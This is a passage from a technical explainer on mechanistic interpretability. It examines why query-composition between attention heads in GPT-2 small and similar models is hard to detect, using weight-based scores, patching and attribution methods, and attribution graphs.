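Suppose the stream has 768 numbers and two heads each use only two directions. The top left corners of their matrices are below, and every other entry is zero.

$$W'_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The earlier head writes strongly along direction 1 and weakly along direction 2. The later head's query responds weakly to direction 2 and strongly to direction 3. The product's only nonzero entry is a 1 in the middle, so its norm is 1. Each matrix has a norm of $\sqrt{101}$, about 10, so the score is 1/101, or about 0.01. This is less than a third of what two random heads would get.

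But everything the earlier head writes along direction 2 enters the later head's query. If the earlier head's inputs on real text vary mostly along direction 2, this connection may account for most of the later head's query.

If the shared direction instead has a strength of 10 in both heads and the other two directions each have a strength of 1, the score rises to 100/101, or 0.99, even though the heads use the same directions as before. The composition score thus depends heavily on how strong the shared direction is compared with the others.

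A connection can also be hard to detect when all directions are equally strong. If two heads with 64 directions each, as in GPT-2 small, share one direction exactly and the rest are random, the score rises only from about 0.036 to 0.039. That increase would stand out among random matrices, whose scores hardly vary, but the scores of trained heads vary much more.

### Splitting a head into single directions

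Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, ran into this problem with GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that patching had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head. Their solution was to split the earlier head's matrix into parts with singular value decomposition and score each part separately:

$$W'_{OV} = \sum_{k} s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each part, or component, measures its input along one direction, $v_k$, multiplies the result by a strength, $s_k$, and writes it along another direction, $u_k$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 components because everything it moves passes through a 64-dimensional vector. Merullo and colleagues number them from strongest to weakest, starting at zero, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of head 8.6.

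When each component is scored separately, its strength cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the small example, the earlier head's weak component scores about 0.1 against the later head, and its strong component scores 0. In the example with 64 equal directions, the shared component scores 0.125 and the others about 0.036. Separate scoring makes it easy to find a connection that barely changed the score of the whole matrices.

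In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from one of the names. Merullo and colleagues scored each component of these heads against the QK matrix of name mover 9.9. In every S-inhibition head, one component scored far above the others. For example, component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for its head. Each head therefore seems to affect the name mover's query through a one-dimensional channel.

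They also examined one case each of V- and K-composition. Duplicate-token head 3.0 reaches the values of the S-inhibition heads mainly through two components, so that channel is two-dimensional. No component stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and the keys of induction head 5.5. In this small sample, Q-composition was easier to find from the weights than K-composition.

The type of information passed between heads may explain this better than the type of composition. An S-inhibition head needs only one number to indicate which of two names to avoid. A previous-token head has to encode which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which requires many directions. If so, the method would find Q-composition that carries a simple signal but could miss Q-composition that carries a word, as in the docstring circuit, where an earlier head supplies an argument's name.

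### Do the channels matter when the model runs?

Merullo and colleagues tested the S-inhibition channels on the name task. They mainly measured name mover 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The difference averaged about 0.7 in the unmodified model. Deleting the highest-scoring component from a single S-inhibition head generally lowered it by 7% to 14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 alone had little effect.

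Keeping only that component in each of the S-inhibition heads left the measure at 0.3. Keeping only each head's strongest component instead lowered it to 0.04. So, as in the small example, the channel is not the direction along which these heads write most strongly.

They then replaced a head's output with a chosen multiple of one component's output direction. Pushing component 8.10.1 one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and pushing it the other way made the name mover avoid the second, whichever name was correct. Random heads and other components did not have this effect. The replacement output contained no information from the sentence, so the channel must carry a position rather than a particular name. This agrees with the finding in *Interpretability in the Wild* that the position signal matters most.

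Another experiment swapped the channels' values between nearly identical sentences, which reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and made the model switch names in 35% of cases. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the entire residual stream after layer 8, the figures were 123.6% and 54.8%. The experiments differed, but the comparison suggests that a few directions carry much of the position signal.

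Setting the channels also helps with longer lists. In one task, the prompt lists several objects, then repeats the list in a different order with one missing, and the model has to name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues set the channels of three S-inhibition heads to values based on the right object's place in the list. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. As in the experiment with colored objects in GPT-2 medium, the researchers needed to know the right answer to choose the intervention. The results show that the name mover can use the signal to choose among several objects, though the intervention became unreliable at around nine or ten objects.

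These experiments show that the channels affect the name mover's attention. The weights imply that the signal goes directly into the name mover's query, but the experiments don't show this because they let the changed output reach every later component.

### Looking for unknown connections

All of this work started from heads whose roles were already known. Merullo and colleagues also used component scores to look for other heads that might influence where name mover 9.9 attends. Components of heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3 scored highly, and component 8.3.0 scored highest.

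Head 8.3 attends to words that would make sense as the next word. In a test on 84 sentence pairs, it attended from a verb to an earlier noun much more strongly when the noun was a likely object of the verb. For example, it attended to "pork" from "eating" but not from "drinking". It does not copy the words it attends to. Removing component 8.3.0 changed the name mover's behaviour on the name task by less than 0.01.

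To test whether head 8.3's output determines which word the name mover copies, Merullo and colleagues added a large multiple of the component's output direction to the residual stream. On average, this slightly increased the name mover's attention to the word head 8.3 had selected, but the effect varied between examples. They suggest that some such interaction occurs but leave the details open.

This case is a better test of the method than the known circuit, because the answer was not already known from patching. Searching the weights produced a plausible candidate but not a convincing case of Q-composition. A search like this also produces false leads, because the layers before head 9.9 contain 108 heads with 6,912 components in total, and some of those components will score highly by chance.

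### Comparing whole subspaces

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) also removes the influence of strength, but keeps each head whole. It compares the subspace of the residual stream that the earlier head can write to with the subspace that the later head's query matrix reads from. In GPT-2 small, each subspace has 64 dimensions.

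To measure their overlap, find the two directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. This is the first principal angle. Then find the closest pair among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and continue until there are 64 angles. The projection kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_k$$

A direction that both subspaces share has an angle of zero and adds 1, while a direction in one that is perpendicular to everything in the other adds 0. For example, a floor and a vertical wall are two-dimensional subspaces that meet in a line, so their projection kernel is 1. If the wall leaned to 30 degrees from the floor, the value would be 1.75.

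For heads in GPT-2 small, the projection kernel ranges from 0 to 64. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces, it averages $64^2/768$, or about 5.3. In the example with two directions per head, the kernel is 1 whether the shared direction is weak or strong, while the composition score goes from 0.01 to 0.99.

The projection kernel ignores strength, so a direction along which a head hardly ever writes counts as much as its main one. The kernel also sums over 64 directions, so a one-dimensional channel adds only about 1 to a background of 5.3. It suits signals that take up many directions better than narrow ones, for which splitting a head into components works better.

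Across all 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small, the projection kernel and the composition score rank query connections similarly, with a correlation of 0.885. But their rankings differ for the highest-scoring pairs, which are the only ones a researcher looking for circuits examines. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation is −0.251. Selecting pairs this way tends to lower the correlation by itself, but the two top lists do contain quite different heads.

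The 20 highest projection kernels for queries include the connections from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to two backup name movers. These connections are absent from the top composition scores. But the projection kernel does not recover the whole circuit. Of the twelve possible pairs between the four S-inhibition heads and the three name movers, Yamagiwa and colleagues point out only 8.10 to 9.6 among the top 20.

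### How well the scores find known heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how well each score picks out the heads involved in the name task. They labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, mostly following *Interpretability in the Wild*. They then ranked all pairs by score and, going down the list, recorded the share of heads seen so far that were labelled (precision) and the share of all labelled heads seen so far (recall). They summarised the result as the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25, the share of heads with labels, for a random one.

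The table gives this area for rankings by query and key connections. The reduced score applies the composition formula only to the earlier head's matrix that writes to the residual stream and the later head's matrix that reads from it. For queries, these are $W'_O$ and $W_Q$, so the score leaves out the earlier head's value matrix and the later head's key matrix.

| Model | Measure | Queries | Keys |
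|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2 small | reduced score | 0.245 | 0.359 |
| GPT-2 small | projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 |
| BLOOM-560M | composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 |
| BLOOM-560M | reduced score | 0.266 | 0.261 |
| BLOOM-560M | projection kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | reduced score | 0.152 | 0.379 |
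| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | projection kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 |

In GPT-2 small, the composition score detected connections through queries no better than chance, and connections through keys somewhat better. With the projection kernel, the difference between queries and keys almost disappears. A researcher who relied on the composition score could conclude that GPT-2 small's queries are poorly connected to its known circuit, when the problem lies in the score.

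The other two models do not show a consistent disadvantage for queries either. In BLOOM, the composition score does about equally badly for queries and keys, while the projection kernel does better for queries. In Qwen, both measures do better for keys. The labels for these models come from a different study, so the figures are best compared within each model.

The reduced score helps show where the improvement comes from. In GPT-2 small, leaving out the two extra matrices raises the query figure by only 0.018, and ignoring strength adds another 0.201. In BLOOM, leaving out the extra matrices accounts for more than half of the improvement. Unequal strengths are therefore the main problem in GPT-2 small but not in BLOOM.

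This test shows whether a score finds heads with known roles, not whether it finds real query connections. A pair counts in a score's favour if its heads are labelled, even if neither affects the other's query. More than half of the labelled heads in GPT-2 small are previous-token, duplicate-token or induction heads, whose established connections in the name-picking circuit run through keys and values. A real query connection between two unlabelled heads counts as a mistake if the score finds it.

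Linear centered kernel alignment, a general measure of matrix similarity, reaches 0.337 for queries in GPT-2 small, well above the composition score. Its top pairs are mostly late heads densely connected to one another, and many of the labelled heads are also in late layers, so a score can do fairly well on this test without measuring composition. A better test would use pairs that path patching into the query had confirmed and pairs that it had ruled out.

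### MLPs and layer normalisation

All of these scores cover only the direct path between two heads, so a pair could score zero even if the earlier head strongly affects the later head's query through an MLP. Extending the matrix product through the MLP would not solve this, because no single matrix describes an MLP's effect on every input.

Scores computed from weights can also depend on how layer normalisation is handled. Merging its learned weights into the heads' matrices, a common preprocessing step, leaves the model's output unchanged, so a good measure should hardly change either. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring connections for each of queries, keys and values, and counted how many of the 60 were between two labelled heads. After this preprocessing, the count went from 18 to 17 for the projection kernel and from 3 to 0 for the composition score.

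The scaling factor in layer normalisation depends on the text, so the weights also do not show how large an earlier head's contribution will be when it reaches the query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) avoids this problem by converting models to work without layer normalisation. It can then split an induction head's attention score exactly into contributions from each query part and each key part. The paper studies masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens and can use text on both sides. Findings from a converted model apply to the original only if the conversion preserved the circuit.

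### Rotary encoding and shared keys

The composition score requires a single QK matrix for each head, and models with rotary encoding do not have one. Merullo and colleagues note this limitation. In Pythia-160m, which uses rotary encoding, they found an S-inhibition head through path patching instead. One component again carried most of the head's signal.

Comparing the query matrix directly with the earlier head's output, as the reduced score and the projection kernel do, might reveal query-composition from the weights alone. The rotation acts on the query only after $W_Q$ has read the stream, so it does not change which directions the query can use. It does affect which sources the query will match, but these measures cannot detect that effect.

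Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values to save memory. Heads in the same group therefore have identical key scores with any earlier head. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct uses this design, and Yamagiwa and colleagues left it out of part of their analysis because of the many ties. Its higher figures for keys may partly reflect the sharing, since a strong key connection to one head is also counted for every other head in the group. Each head still has its own query matrix, so the sharing does not create ties in query scores.

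### From a possible connection to one in use

Even a perfect measure of the direct route would show only that the later head's query could use what the earlier head writes, and whether it does depends on the text. The composition score weights all input directions equally, but a model's actual activations are concentrated in some of them. The projection kernel for queries leaves out the later head's key matrix, so it can be high even if the earlier head's output changes every source's attention score by the same amount, which softmax cancels.

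These scores also don't show where the earlier head attends. Head 4.7 in GPT-2 small has high projection kernels with many later heads, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it often attends to its own position. A high query score for such a head doesn't mean that the later head's query contains anything from elsewhere in the text.

Some recent methods therefore combine the weights with activations from particular prompts. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats a head's singular vectors as channels that are open only when two tokens activate a matching pair of directions in the QK matrix and there is a signal along a direction that the OV matrix reads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also splits QK matrices into singular vectors, and combines these with the outputs of earlier components on a given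 prompt.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses 100 prompts from the name task to rank the earlier heads by how much they contribute to the name movers, separately for queries, keys and values. The ranking leaves out the first layer, on the hypothesis that components there contribute to every prompt, whether or not the model is doing the task. Such a constant contribution could look like an important connection in the weights without helping to explain why the model chose one name over another.

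These methods can distinguish an active connection from an unused one, but they lose the main advantage of working from weights, which is that the results don't depend on prompts. They can miss Q-composition that the chosen prompts don't trigger.

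## When do patching experiments miss query-composition?

Unlike scores computed from weights, patching shows which connections matter on real prompts, but it can miss Q-composition too. A researcher may patch the query together with the key and value, choose two prompts on which the query is the same, or rely on a fast estimate that is often badly wrong for queries and keys. Several heads may also supply the same signal, so changing any one of them has little effect.

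### Separate inputs for the query, key and value

A patching experiment can detect query-composition only if it treats the later head's query, key and value as separate inputs and replaces the earlier head's contribution to the query alone. Researchers did this by hand, one group of heads at a time, when they found the name-picking circuit. Some automated methods do it and others don't.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which starts with every connection in the model and works backwards from the output. It replaces what passes along one connection with its value from an altered prompt, and permanently removes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold.

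ACDC can give each head separate query, key and value inputs, but Conmy and colleagues merged them in the main run on GPT-2 small's name task, which let the search finish in eight minutes. The search found nine heads, all in the known 26-head circuit, but it couldn't show whether a connection between two of them ran through the query, the key or the value. Their software now always separates the three.

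The way search methods are graded can also hide query connections. To score ACDC, Conmy and colleagues turned circuits from earlier studies into lists of correct connections. One of these circuits completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the original study, all the earlier layers fed the queries of the circuit's middle-layer heads. Those connections would have made up more than half of the circuit, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs, plus the connections among the circuit's own heads. Finding a head outside the circuit that wrote to these queries would therefore lower a search method's score.

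Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced ACDC's many runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), always separates queries, keys and values. For a connection from an earlier head into a later head's query, the estimated effect is

$$(a^{\text{alt}} - a^{\text{orig}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_Q}$$

where $a^{\text{orig}}$ and $a^{\text{alt}}$ are the earlier head's outputs on the original and altered prompts, $L$ is the measure of the model's answer, such as the logit difference, and $x_Q$ is the input to the later head's query. The gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes as that input changes. It depends only on where the connection ends, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in the model.

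ACDC and EAP both treat an MLP as a separate component. If an earlier head affects a later head's query through an MLP, they record one connection from the earlier head to the MLP and another from the MLP to the query, but not that the two heads compose.

Several methods build on these estimates. EAP-IG averages gradients from several inputs. AtP\* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) scores each query, key and value at each token position. It can identify a query that matters but not which earlier component wrote the relevant information, so establishing composition requires another experiment. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a correction for curvature but scores whole heads.

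| Method | What it scores | Separates queries, keys and values? | Where the effect comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-head patching | heads | no | running the model |
| Path patching | chosen connections | if the researcher does so | running the model |
| ACDC | all connections | optional | running the model |
| EAP | all connections | yes | one gradient |
| EAP-IG | all connections | yes | average of several gradients |
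| AtP\* | queries, keys, values and head outputs | yes, but doesn't identify the earlier head | gradient, with attention recomputed |
| Curvature correction | heads | no | gradient and curvature |

### Attention saturation

A gradient describes what a very small change would do. Patching often makes a large change, and softmax can respond to large and small changes very differently. Suppose a destination has two sources, and the first one's score is higher by a gap $g$. Its attention weight is

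$$A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

With a gap of 8, the first source gets 0.9997 of the attention. Suppose an earlier head created the whole gap through the query. If we patch that head and the gap falls to 0, the first source's weight falls to 0.5.

The gradient estimate multiplies the change in the gap by the slope of the curve at the start. The slope is $A(1-A)$, or about 0.000335, and the gap changes by 8, so the estimate is 0.0027. This is nearly 190 times too small. In a ranking of thousands of connections, this one would look negligible, although it determines where the head attends. This problem is called attention saturation. When one source has nearly all the attention, small changes in the scores barely change the attention.

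The estimate is instead too large if it starts from the unsaturated end. At a gap of 0 the slope is 0.25, so raising the gap to 8 is estimated to add 2 to the attention weight. That is four times the real change, and an attention weight cannot exceed 1.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with exact patching in the four-layer docstring model and found that the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects. The largest errors they examined were overestimates for connections that start at the embeddings, so saturation is not the only problem.

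In GPT-2 small's name task, EAP's scores for connections out of the S-inhibition heads centred on zero, while those for connections out of the name movers were mostly negative, as expected for heads that support the right answer. The S-inhibition scores cover every connection that leaves those heads, and most of these connections probably do nothing, so a centre of zero does not necessarily mean that EAP missed the best-known case of Q-composition. Saturation is an unlikely cause of the scores near zero. The name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the right name on average, and if attention is split between two sources, the softmax slope at that point is 0.24, close to its maximum.

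### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues studied these errors in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked each query, key, value and head output by its estimated effect and by its true effect, measured by patching. Many components with large true effects had low estimates, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these missed queries and keys changed the attention weights a lot, as expected if saturation caused the low estimates.

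Their correction calculates the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for what comes after it. For queries it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the altered prompt and store the queries.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store the keys and attention weights.
3. Combine each altered query with the original keys and apply softmax, which gives the attention weights the head would have had.
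4. Multiply the change in each attention weight by the gradient of the answer with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

The method is similar for keys, but each key affects the attention of every later position. An efficient algorithm can correct all queries and keys with less computation than two extra runs of the model.

On a prompt that asks Pythia-12B for Barcelona's country, the correction removed many of the false negatives among attention components and accounted for most of the improvement that Kramár and colleagues obtained. They also measured how many runs a researcher would need to find and confirm the most important components. They recommend the correction for attention components when averaging over many prompts. Their results concern rankings and the number of runs needed, so they do not show how close the corrected estimates are to the true effects.

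Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation is a second cause of false negatives. A component may affect the answer directly and also have an opposite effect through later components. If the two nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. Q-composition in GPT-2 small is a likely example, although they did not test it. The name movers raise "Mary" directly, but they also change the query of head 10.7 in a way that makes that head lower "Mary". To address cancellation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the estimate many times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer. Methods that score connections need this less, because they score the direct effect and the effect through the query separately.

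AtP\* could be extended to connections, but this would take more compute. The correction has to calculate a new set of attention weights for each connection into a query or key. According to Kramár and colleagues' formula, this multiplies the main part of the compute needed to score such connections in a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions by 8 for a 15-token prompt and by about 106 for a 1,000-token text. Connections into values don't need this correction.

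### Other remedies for saturation

EAP-IG deals with saturation by using more than one gradient. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), it moves the input embeddings in a straight line from the altered prompt to the original one and averages the gradients at points along the way. Some of these points should lie where the attention is not saturated. Zhang and Wang's method instead adds the curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes, and can split the patch into several smaller steps.

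The table applies each idea to the example with two sources, where the gap falls from 8 to 0.

| Estimate | Predicted fall in attention |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 0.0027 |
| Gradient and curvature, one step | 0.0134 |
| Gradient and curvature, five steps | 0.4759 |
| Average gradient at five evenly spaced gaps | 0.4996 |
| Softmax recomputed | 0.4997 |
| True value | 0.4997 |

The estimate with a single curvature correction is still 37 times too small, because the curve starts nearly flat and has very little curvature there. Both multi-step methods do well here. In a real model, EAP-IG may do worse than the table suggests, because it blends the embeddings of different words and the gap may not shrink evenly along the way. Syed and colleagues suspected that such blends are abnormal inputs for a model, and blamed them for the overestimates in the docstring model.

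*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) shows how much a few missed connections can matter. The smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the components in the known name-picking circuit recovered none of the model's performance when run on its own. The equivalent circuit for the task with years recovered 51%. On a third task, making verbs agree with their subjects, EAP-IG's circuit performed well but EAP's performed poorly, probably because it lacked a connection from the embeddings to the first MLP. These results show that EAP misses important connections, but not that the missed connections are mainly in queries.

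Zhang and Wang found that head 4.11 in GPT-2 small ranks 7th by its true effect on the name task, but an ordinary gradient estimate ranks it 27th and underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The curvature correction moves it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang describe it as a duplicate-token head, but other studies of the circuit classify it as a previous-token head, whose output affects the keys of the induction heads. Zhang and Wang patched the whole head, so it is not certain that the error arises in those keys.

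They also argue that most of the error comes from the rest of the network rather than from the patched component, and that local corrections such as AtP\* are therefore incomplete. Their measurements support this for MLP neurons, where a correction based only on the neuron's own curvature increased the error. But they left AtP\* out of their comparison, and its correction for queries and keys recalculates the softmax instead of using local curvature.

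### Saturation affects keys as much as queries

The attention weight depends on the gap between scores, regardless of whether a query or a key created it. If an earlier head had produced the gap of 8 by changing the first source's key, the gradient estimate would again be 0.0027. Saturation therefore hides K-composition as well as Q-composition. K-composition may be slightly easier to detect, because a key affects many destinations and the attention may be unsaturated at some of them. Kramár and colleagues report the misses for queries and keys together, so their results do not show whether this matters in practice.

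Unlike queries and keys, values affect a head's output linearly, because the output is their attention-weighted sum. A change in one value is therefore multiplied by that source's attention weight. When the weight is 0.9997, nearly the whole change reaches the output, and the gradient captures this step exactly. A saturated head can thus appear to use only V-composition, even if earlier heads determined where it attends by changing its query or key.

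This can help explain why researchers who use gradients report Q- and K-composition less often than V-composition. It can't explain why they report Q-composition less often than K-composition. It also doesn't apply to studies that used exact patching, including the original study of the name-picking circuit.

Exact patching can also find little effect through the attention weights for a different reason. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a source with a small attention weight $\alpha$ gets a large one only after its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. The second source in the example starts with a weight of 0.0003, so its score must rise by about 8 relative to the first. A patch that raises it by 3 does almost nothing, and exact patching measures this correctly. When Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole residual stream at a position while holding the attention weights fixed, 90% of the effect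 remained, so most of it did not depend on changes in queries or keys. This result, too, does not separate the effect of queries from that of keys.

### Prompts that leave the query unchanged

Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Kramár and colleagues note in a footnote that patching a head's query may have a negligible effect if the query is the same on both prompts, so they scored each head's output as well as its query, key and value.

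Their own prompts show how this can happen. One pair asks for a country:

- City: Barcelona, Country:
- City: Beijing, Country:

At the last position, the model has to look for a country in both prompts. If an earlier head contributes "look for a country" to a later head's query, replacing the earlier head's output with its output from the other prompt leaves that information in place. This pair of prompts is good for finding where the model stores facts about Barcelona, which affect keys and values. To find where the later head's query gets its information, one could keep "Barcelona" and change "Country" to "Language". The key and value at "Barcelona" would then be identical in both prompts, because the causal mask prevents them from depending on later words.

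Another of their prompt pairs favours queries for the same reason. Both begin "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar", but one continues with Michael and the other with Ashley. The first two names come before the prompts differ, so patching the key at either name has no effect. A later head can divide its attention between those names differently only if its query changes.

The kind of composition a study finds therefore depends partly on which part of the prompt the researchers varied. They plausibly vary the facts in a text more often than the question at the end, which would make them more likely to miss query-composition. This argument rests on a few examples rather than a count of the prompts researchers use.

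Conmy and colleagues found direct evidence of the general problem when they tested ACDC on small transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit was certain. ACDC missed every component that depended only on token positions, because positions were the same in the original and altered prompts. To find these components, they had to randomise the position embeddings in the altered prompts. Queries in GPT-2 small carry position signals, among other things, but this test did not examine queries separately.

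Replacing activations with averages has the same weakness, since an average keeps whatever is constant across the inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* avoided part of the problem by averaging over sentences with three different names, because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name occurs twice, which is central to the task. But it averaged separately for each sentence template, which kept the grammar constant. The grammar was also constant in its patching experiments, so neither method could detect grammatical information in a query.

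Setting activations to zero also removes constant information. With this method, ACDC recovered the compiled circuits perfectly without any change to the positions. In trained language models, however, zeros can disrupt later components that rely on a typical input. On the docstring task, using zeros produced a larger circuit that reproduced the model's predictions much less accurately.

### Signals from many heads and MLPs

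Patching one component at a time may miss query-composition when a query combines small contributions from many components. Softmax makes these contributions even harder to detect. Suppose four earlier heads each contribute 2 to the gap of 8. The table shows what happens as a researcher removes them.

| Heads removed | Gap | Attention to the first source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.9975 |
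| 2 | 4 | 0.9820 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8808 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5000 |

Removing any one of the four heads lowers the attention by only 0.002. These effects add up to less than 0.01, although the heads together account for a change of 0.5. Better gradients do not help, because the true effect of each single patch is this small, so the researcher has to patch the heads as a group.

Researchers have found such spreading in several models, including GPT-2 small on the years task, and Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on the sentence-labelling task. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that GPT-2 small still did well on the name task after losing any single MLP except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together. That experiment measured the model's answer, not its queries, so it does not show how much the MLPs contribute to any query.

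Query signals may be spread across more sources than key signals, because in all the known cases the later head forms its query at the last token, where the model has to combine everything relevant to its answer. A key such as "the previous token was A" needs only one head. But key signals can also have many sources, as the sentence classes in Qwen3-4B do. Existing measurements do not compare queries and keys in the same way, so the claim that spreading hides queries in particular is still an inference.

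Group patching is also difficult because there are so many possible groups. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives more than 10,000 possible pairs alone. Researchers usually group only heads that they have already found individually or that have similar attention patterns. This can easily miss a group whose heads have small individual effects and different attention patterns.

### Effects that need a change on both sides

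An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so the effect of changing one can depend on the other. In the docstring model, for example, the later head attends to the right argument only if the name in its query matches the name in that argument's key.

Whether patching one side reveals the mechanism depends on the direction of the experiment. If the researcher starts with the original prompt and corrupts either the query or the key, the two no longer match and the answer gets worse, so either patch reveals the mechanism. If the researcher starts with the altered prompt and restores only the query or only the key, the two still don't match, because only one of them encodes the original name. The attention returns only when both are restored.

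Corrupting only the query or only the key can miss both query-composition and key-composition when either side alone is enough to keep attention high. Suppose the attention scores of two positions differ by 8, with the query-side and key-side contributions each adding 4. Removing one contribution lowers the attention by less than 0.02, to 0.982. Removing both lowers it to 0.5.

All this follows from the formula for attention scores, but the studies of known cases have not measured how often it hides Q-composition. Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations needed to estimate the interactions between all pairs of components grows with the square of the number of components. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* did notably worse on the name task when they restored activations instead of corrupting them, and they could not satisfactorily explain why. Interactions between queries and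 keys might contribute, but no experiment has tested this.

These interactions also hide key-composition. They would hide query-composition more only if researchers tended to patch keys first and dropped queries when patching them alone had no effect, or if they treated a failure to restore the answer through the query as evidence that the query did not matter.

### When other heads take over

Redundancy can hide even the most important heads. The three name movers in GPT-2 small have the largest direct effect on the right answer, yet when the researchers removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers called the eight most influential heads after the removal backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, while the others had more varied attention patterns. The researchers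 suspected that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model, had made it robust to missing components.

Anyone who judged the name movers by this experiment alone would conclude that they hardly matter and see no reason to examine what enters their queries. The researchers avoided this mistake because they had first measured each head's direct effect on the output, which other heads cannot compensate for.

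The same problem can arise when two earlier heads each write a signal that is enough to steer a later head's query. Patching either one alone changes nothing, so a method that tests each connection separately misses both. ACDC does better because it tests connections one after another, and those it has removed stay out during later tests. Once the first head's connection is gone, removing the second changes the output, so ACDC keeps the second. The resulting circuit works but includes only one of the two real connections, and which one depends on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results on an induction task.

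Compensation also affects path patching into queries. In the name-picking experiments, the researchers changed the name movers' queries and let all later heads respond before measuring the answer. They also looked directly at the name movers' attention weights, which avoids the problem. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads use the name movers' output in their own queries, so the backup heads may partly offset the change to the answer. The measured effect of the S-inhibition heads would then be smaller than their effect on the name movers.

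## Why did attribution graphs leave query-composition out, and what do they show now?

Unlike patching, which tests a list of heads and MLPs to see which matter, an attribution graph starts from the model's answer on one prompt and traces it back through features. Features are directions in the model's activations that usually match a concept people can recognise. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, introduced the version of attribution graphs that most later work builds on. Its graphs could not show Q-composition because the method holds every head's attention weights fixed.

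### How the graphs are built

Single neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a wide network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with only a few of its features active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. With the largest transcoder in place of its MLPs, an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as before on half of the test prompts.

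To study a particular prompt, they correct this imperfect copy by adding an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. They also hold the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values in the original model. The copy then reproduces the original's activations on that prompt exactly.

Fixing these values also makes the copy simple enough to take apart. With constant attention weights, a head's output is a fixed linear function of the stream at its sources, so the direct effect of one feature on another is a single number:

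$$\text{edge}_{g \to t} = a_g\, w_{g \to t}$$

Here $a_g$ is the activity of the earlier feature $g$, and $w_{g \to t}$ adds up all the paths from $g$ to the later feature $t$, through the residual stream and heads. The edges into a feature sum to its input. If the attention weights could change, the effect of one feature would depend on many others through the softmax, and no such sum would exist.

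Elhage and colleagues had already proposed analyzing a transformer in two steps, first explaining what the model does given its attention patterns and then explaining the patterns. The 2025 graphs cover only the first step.

### What disappears when attention is fixed

Suppose a head gives one source 0.95 of its attention. A feature at that source has an activity of 2 and connects to a later feature through the head's OV matrix with a weight of 3, so the graph shows an edge of 2 × 3 × 0.95 = 5.7. Now suppose another feature, at the destination, contributes to the head's query, and without it the attention would be only 0.5. The edge would then be 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0. The query feature therefore accounts for almost half of the effect, but the graph does not attribute any of it to that feature.

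A feature that acts on a key is left out in the same way. The graphs still include V-composition, because the paths in $w_{g \to t}$ include chains in which one head copies what another head has moved. They therefore show heads passing information along, but not one head influencing where another attends.

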